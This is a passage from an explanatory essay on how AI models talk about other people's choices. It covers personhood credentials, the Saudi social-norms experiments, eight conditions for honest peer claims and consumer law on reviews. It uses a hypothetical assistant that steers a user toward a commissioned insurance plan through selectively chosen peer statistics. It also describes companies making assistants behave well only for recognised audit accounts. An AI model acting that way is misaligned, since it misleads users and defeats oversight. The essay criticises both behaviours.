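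An audit that uses invented users could miss a good deal. These users lack years of past messages, so an assistant that relies on such a history may treat them differently from real users. A company could also recognise the test accounts and make the assistant behave well for them, or change the assistant the week after the audit. Comparing the results with transcripts donated by real users would help, but the transcripts would need careful editing to protect the friends mentioned in them.

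### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Another approach is to make fake crowds harder to create. Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real person who doesn't already have one. An issuer checks the person once, for example by looking at a passport or scanning an iris, and gives them a digital credential. A website can then limit each person to one account or one review.

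The obvious objection is privacy. The issuer may hold a sensitive database, and a government or company that linked the credential to someone's accounts could find out everything they had written. This would endanger dissidents and anyone who asks for advice about abuse or illness under a false name. People who lack documents or refuse a scan could also be excluded from public discussion.

Supporters reply that a site needs to know only that someone is a distinct person, not who they are. A credential can use cryptography to produce a different code for each website, so that one site can recognise a second account from the same person but two sites can't match their records. Having several issuers and several ways to qualify would exclude fewer people and give any single issuer less power. A site could also let unverified people post, and use credentials only when it counts votes or averages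 ratings.

These replies answer much of the objection to sites tracking people, but less of the objection to issuers. Someone still has to check the passport, and users have to trust the issuer to delete their data as promised. People can also reveal their identity through what they write, even if the credential hides it. Requiring proof for a product rating therefore seems easier to justify than requiring it for every political comment or question to an assistant.

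The credential would not show that an opinion is sincere. The Amazon customers who wrote five-star reviews in return for a refund were real people and would have passed the check. People could also rent out their credentials or let an AI agent post for them. But the credential would make it more expensive to obtain many verified accounts. Verifying a thousand accounts with American phone numbers costs about $260. If people charged $20 each for the use of their credentials, a thousand would cost $20,000, and each person could supply only one.

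Provenance labels record where content came from. A camera or an AI service can attach a signed record to an image, and a language model can leave a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in its choice of words. These labels work when the maker of the content cooperates, but the operators who ran downloaded models with the safeguards disabled would have no reason to add one. A short comment also contains too few words for a reliable watermark. If readers came to assume that people had written all unlabelled posts, labelling could make those operators' posts more convincing. It would also mark an honest review as AI-generated if the reviewer had used an assistant to translate it.

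## What honest use of information about peers requires

Even without fake reviews and biased assistants, it would be unclear how an assistant should talk about other people when its information is genuine. People often misjudge what others think, and some of them make worse decisions as a result. An assistant that played safe by never mentioning other people would leave those mistakes uncorrected.

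### Correcting a false belief

For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott asked young married men in Saudi Arabia whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Most thought they should, and most underestimated how many other men agreed. When people wrongly believe their opinion is unusual, those who fear disapproval keep quiet, and their silence makes the opinion look unusual. In a survey for the study, men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged others' views far more than men who often did.

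The main experiment took place in Riyadh in October 2017, with 500 married men aged 18 to 35. They came in groups of 30 from the same part of the city, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. The men answered anonymously on their phones, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a $20 prize for the closest guess, and about three-quarters guessed too low. The researchers showed a random half of the men the true result for their group. Finally, each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs.

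Among men who did not see the true result, 23% chose the job service. Seeing it raised that share by 9 percentage points. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%. The other men did not respond to the result. If the men had simply been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, both groups would probably have responded.

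The researchers had the men phoned again three to five months later. About 16% of those who had seen the true result reported that their wife had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. About 6% and 1%, respectively, reported that she had interviewed for one. The study was too small to show whether more wives had found work. The figures rely on the husbands' reports and leave out about a quarter of the original participants.

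A second experiment gave the information to women. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told a random group of them that 82% of about 1,500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35 had agreed in a national survey that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Among the women told this, 33% chose the mall job, compared with 18% of the rest, and 26% turned up to do it, compared with 15%.

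The men in the survey might have been giving the answer they thought respectable. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave half of them a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody could work out any one man's view. The result implied 80% support, almost the same as the direct question. A later survey of students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the underestimation but found quite different patterns in answers about how women's work affects their families. An assistant that turned the 82% into "most men think it's good for the family" would therefore be claiming something the first survey did not measure.

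Which true fact an assistant reports also matters. The 82% is an injunctive norm. In the same national survey, only 4% of the men had a wife who worked outside the home, which is a descriptive norm. An assistant that reported only the 4% would have been accurate but reinforced the misunderstanding.

These effects are much larger than those of most norm messages, which seem to do little on average once researchers correct for publication bias. One likely reason is that the Saudi participants learned something surprising that removed an obstacle to what many of them already wanted. Other corrections can do harm. When frugal households learned that their neighbours used more electricity, they seemed to use more themselves. The case for reporting what peers think is strongest when people misjudge their peers and the mistake holds them back.

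### Eight conditions

The ways in which social proof misleads people suggest eight conditions for an honest claim about peers.

1. The claim is true, and the assistant gives its source. Otherwise the user can't tell a real count from a stock phrase.
2. The assistant names the group and its size. "People like you" may share nothing with the user except her age, and a majority of nine people is weaker evidence than a majority of nine thousand.
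3. The assistant decides whom to report on before it looks at what they chose. If it looks first, it can find three friends who support almost any product.
4. It doesn't count copied opinions as separate ones. Ten people who relied on the same source may be worth fewer than two independent judges.
5. The information bears on the user's question. Colleagues' bills can help her estimate what a plan would cost, but their approval can't.
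6. The assistant discloses who profits if she follows the advice, because she would check a sales pitch more carefully than a neutral opinion.
7. Anyone it names has agreed to this. A friend's name lends weight to a product the friend may no longer like, and can reveal something private.
8. The assistant reports disagreement, with the reasons if it has them, because people find a group harder to resist when it seems unanimous.

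The sixth and seventh conditions would matter even if the evidence were perfect, because users have a right to know whose interests an adviser serves and their friends have a right to refuse to appear in an advert.

### One message, rewritten

Suppose the woman choosing a health insurance plan asks which of two plans, A and B, would cost her less. Plan B has the lower premium and the higher deductible. The assistant can read her employer's enrolment records, and the company that runs it earns a commission from B's insurer. It replies:

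> Most people like you choose plan B, including your friend Ana.

The assistant should first replace "most people like you" with a count and a source. It could say that it looked at 50 colleagues aged 25 to 34 and that 36 of them were on plan B.

> Your employer's records show that 36 of your 50 colleagues aged 25 to 34 were on plan B last year, including your friend Ana.

This version is nearly as persuasive. A majority of 72% is clear, and an exact figure may sound more convincing than "most". But she can now ask why the assistant picked her age group. A plan's cost depends more directly on how much care a person needs than on age, and the assistant may have used age because it gave the largest majority. A better comparison is with the 100 colleagues whose medical costs were close to hers, 60 of whom were on plan B.

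The employer had put 15 of those 60 people on plan B by default, so they hadn't chosen it. Of the 85 who did choose a plan, 45 picked B and 40 picked A. Twelve of the 45 signed up at a presentation by B's insurer, so their choices may all reflect one sales talk. If those 12 counted as a single opinion, B would have 34 supporters to A's 40.

> Of the 85 colleagues with medical costs like yours who chose a plan last year, 45 picked B and 40 picked A. Twelve of those who picked B did so at a presentation by its insurer. Your friend Ana picked B.

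Only a slim majority remains, and the message still leaves out how these choices turned out. Within a year, 15 of the 45 people who picked B had left it, mostly because of bills they hadn't expected, compared with four of the 40 who picked A.

Ana may not want her friends to know which insurance she has, since it could hint at her health. The assistant has to ask her before mentioning it. Even if she agrees, it can't mention her and leave out another friend who also agreed but gave up plan B. People who like their plan may be more willing to be named, so the friends who give permission are already a selected group. In this case, the assistant leaves Ana out. It should also avoid giving counts for tiny groups, because a count from a group of three colleagues could reveal what one of them chose.

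With the commission added, the message reads:

> Plan B's insurer pays us a commission if you choose it. Your employer's records for last year cover 85 colleagues who had medical costs like yours and chose a plan themselves. Of these, 45 picked B (12 of them at a presentation by its insurer) and 40 picked A. A third of those who picked B left the plan within a year, mostly because of unexpected bills, compared with a tenth of those who picked A.

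The new message replaces the original's majority, resemblance and friend with an even split, a warning and a declared interest, and she may well choose A after reading it. Nobody has tested a rewrite like this, but the experiments with friends' names and unanimous groups suggest that the removed elements had some persuasive effect.

Part of this loss is a real drawback. If plan B suits her, the honest message is less likely to persuade her to choose it. However, the original message would have been just as persuasive if plan B suited her badly.

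The assistant can make up some of the difference with reasons that don't depend on anyone else's choice. Suppose plan B's premiums are $1,200 a year lower, but she would pay the first $3,000 of her medical bills instead of the first $500. If the insurer pays everything above those amounts, B is cheaper as long as her bills stay below $1,700. The assistant could then report how many of the 100 colleagues had bills above $1,700 in the following year. That is more useful to her than knowing which plan they chose, because it is evidence of what her own bills might be.

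### Whether the law reaches a true but selected claim

If the assistant had stopped at the first correction, it would have told her, in a private chat, only that 36 of her 50 colleagues of a similar age were on plan B. That is true, but it leaves out everyone who regretted the choice. Legislators wrote most rules on fake reviews with public falsehoods in mind, so it is hard to say which of them apply to a true but incomplete statement made in private.

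In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had a rule on reviews and testimonials since October 2024. The rule, attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), bans businesses from writing, selling or knowingly buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. Businesses also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive, or buy fake followers. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (as of 2025).

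The rule would probably cover an invented Ana. An insurer's assistant that made up a satisfied customer would be producing a testimonial as the rule defines it, which is an advertising message that people are likely to take as a customer's real opinion or experience. The ban on false testimonials probably wouldn't cover a real Ana who did choose plan B, because it concerns only whether the person exists, used the product and had the experience described. A count of enrolled colleagues doesn't fit the definition of a review or a testimonial well.

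The rule also bans a business from hiding reviews because they are negative while presenting the rest as most or all of those it received. This ban applies only to the part of a website set aside for reviews. In published answers to questions from businesses, FTC staff explain that it doesn't stop a business from picking very positive reviews for its marketing, but that unrepresentative reviews could still be deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

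Section 5 is therefore the more likely route. It applies to private messages as well as public ones, and an omission can violate it by misleading a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC has to prove this case by case. A case about health insurance would be harder than one about the same message for a phone contract, because states do most of the regulating of health insurance and federal law limits the FTC's role.

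A less obvious provision could apply to the assistant itself. It bars a business from pretending that a website or organisation it controls gives independent opinions on products that include its own. An insurer that ran a supposedly neutral advice assistant could break this rule even if every figure was correct. The rule would not apply if the insurer only paid commission to someone else's assistant, because it would not control that assistant.

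So far the FTC has used the rule mainly against outright fake reviews. According to the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the agency did little publicly for more than a year, then sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. In April 2026 it brought a case against TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller. The case relied on both Section 5 and the new rule (Ferguson and Meador, 2026, *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). According to the FTC, employees and vendors wrote reviews, customers received free products or discounts for five-star reviews, and bots ran profiles that posed as users. TruHeight and its two principals agreed to pay $750,000. In May, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of inventing local repair businesses and posting five-star reviews for them.

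On 24 November 2026, the FTC announced a $100 million settlement with the clothing retailer Shein. *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026) describes an allegation that Shein's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing certain words, but put lower-rated reviews with the same words through extra screening that delayed or blocked them. Shein also allegedly left out reviews from customers who had returned items, yet presented the rest as an accurate picture of buyers' opinions. Such selection would have misled shoppers even if every published review was genuine.

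Hooke (2026) reports in *Shopped at Shein?* that a judge has yet to approve the settlement, in which Shein neither admits nor denies the allegations. The payment also covers late deliveries and other complaints, so it is a poor measure of the penalty for filtering reviews. Fashion Nova, another clothing retailer, paid $4.2 million in an earlier FTC case over blocked negative reviews. Both cases concern reviews on public pages, where a customer could notice that her own complaint never appeared. Nobody is in a position to notice what an assistant leaves out when it selects figures for one user in a private chat.

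In December 2025, the FTC also cancelled its settled order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate customer reviews. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls this step exceptionally rare.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, bans traders from submitting or commissioning false reviews and from "misrepresenting consumer reviews or social endorsements" to promote products. The amending directive gives two examples of manipulation that matter for assistants: publishing only positive reviews, and transferring a person's approval from one thing to another. If Ana had liked the insurer's post about a charity run, an assistant could not present that as support for plan B.

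Enrolment figures aren't reviews, but the directive's general provisions could still apply. They treat factually correct information as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, and they also cover leaving out facts that a consumer needs for an informed decision. In either case, the practice must be likely to change what the consumer decides. The message doesn't have to be public. On paper, then, EU consumer law covers the selected claim if a trader makes it to promote a product, but national authorities would still have to find out about the chat.

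**United Kingdom.** The consumer provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, in force since April 2025, ban fake reviews, reviews that conceal a payment, and the misleading publication of reviews or of information derived from them. An assistant's summary of reviews seems to be such information, and the Act lists giving praise more prominence than criticism as an example of misleading publication. It is unclear whether showing an answer to one user counts as "publishing" it. The Act's general bans on misleading actions and omissions don't require publication, and would be the better basis for a case about enrolment figures. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

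Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

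The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on Article 5 of the AI Act distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects a person's autonomy. The ban covers private chats, and financial harm can count as significant harm. A selectively chosen statistic about peers could well be a deceptive technique, but overpaying for insurance by a few hundred euros would probably not be significant harm. Leaving a seriously ill person with debts they couldn't pay might be. The Act also mentions harm to groups, but whether small losses spread over a million users would qualify is uncertain.

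If an assistant names a user's friend, the friend may have a complaint too. In 2011 users sued Facebook over sponsored stories, which were adverts that included the names of a viewer's friends. The adverts were generally true, but the users complained that Facebook had used their names and pictures in advertising without permission, contrary to a California law. Facebook settled for $20 million, and a federal judge approved the agreement in August 2013. Users who had filed claims received about $15 each. Facebook also agreed to explain the practice more clearly in its terms and to give users more control over whether they appeared.

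A settlement doesn't establish who was right or bind other companies. But the California law has no exception for an advert that only one person sees, so if an assistant used Ana's name to sell plan B without her consent, a similar claim could follow. The law would not help if the assistant wrote "three of your friends", because that names nobody. It also gives no remedy to the user, who may have been misled by the choice of friends. In the EU, data-protection law would also require a legal basis for using Ana's personal data.

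### What developers' own rules leave open

Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 on how its Claude models should behave, states that Claude should never try to create a false impression, including through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". It also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. The message about 36 colleagues would fail that test because the assistant wouldn't be comfortable telling her that it picked her age group to get the biggest majority.

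OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids an assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", for example through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. This wording doesn't quite fit the insurance case, because the agenda there belongs to a company that wants its commission, but the document's separate rules on honesty would still apply.

The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets a warning threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The threshold could trigger safeguards for an unusually persuasive model, but it doesn't address a single misleading remark about an insurance plan.

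These documents don't specify what evidence a model needs before it writes "most people", or whether it needs Ana's permission to mention her choice. A company that builds a shopping assistant on someone else's model may restrict it to certain products, and it is hard to say when that restriction becomes selective emphasis. The rules describe how developers want their models to behave, so an outsider would still need an audit to learn whether the models comply.

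### Whether the conditions ask too much

A critic could object that a rule against picking cases to fit a conclusion condemns all advice, because every adviser leaves things out. For example, an assistant with 200 facts about two insurance plans may mention five of them.

No summary is neutral, but some ways of selecting facts are fairer than others. An assistant can choose the facts most likely to change the user's decision, whichever option they favor. A doctor does this when she mentions a drug's common side effects and its one dangerous one, and skips the rest. Selection becomes dishonest when it depends on who is paying or on a conclusion the assistant has already reached. One check is to change the sponsor and see whether the assistant selects different facts. Another is to ask whether the user would feel misled if she learned what the assistant had left out. For example, a user who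 was told that other people picked plan B would feel misled if she learned that a third of them had abandoned it.

Honesty is harder to judge when an assistant is encouraging someone. An assistant can truthfully tell a smoker who has just relapsed that millions of people have quit. Most attempts to quit fail, and mentioning this might discourage another try. But a smoker who hears only about the successes may take the next relapse as a sign of personal weakness. Saying that many people who quit for good needed several attempts gives a fairer idea of the odds and still offers hope.

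The other objection is that sources and warnings would make assistants tiresome. The original message about plan B had 11 words, and the honest one has more than 70. If every remark about other people grew that much, users would stop reading, and caveats can hide an important fact as easily as omission can.

An assistant can give much less detail when less is at stake. "4.4 stars from 210 Google reviews" gives a source and a number, which is enough for choosing where to have lunch. For a health insurance plan, which lasts a year and may cost thousands, the assistant should write a paragraph. Even then, it can leave some details, such as how it defined similar medical costs, for users who ask.

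Facts that could change the decision belong in the answer itself. Under the FTC's reviews rule, a company insider's disclosure isn't clear and conspicuous if the reader has to click a link or hover over an icon to see it. That requirement doesn't cover an assistant's commission, but the same reasoning applies, because a user who doesn't suspect a commission has no reason to click. Brief warnings can also work, as the short lesson about fake reviews did in the British shopping experiment. But nobody knows whether people would still heed a warning after seeing it a hundred times.

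An assistant can also say nothing about other people. "Plan B is cheaper if your medical bills stay below $1,700 a year" is about as short as the original message and answers her question without relying on what most people choose.
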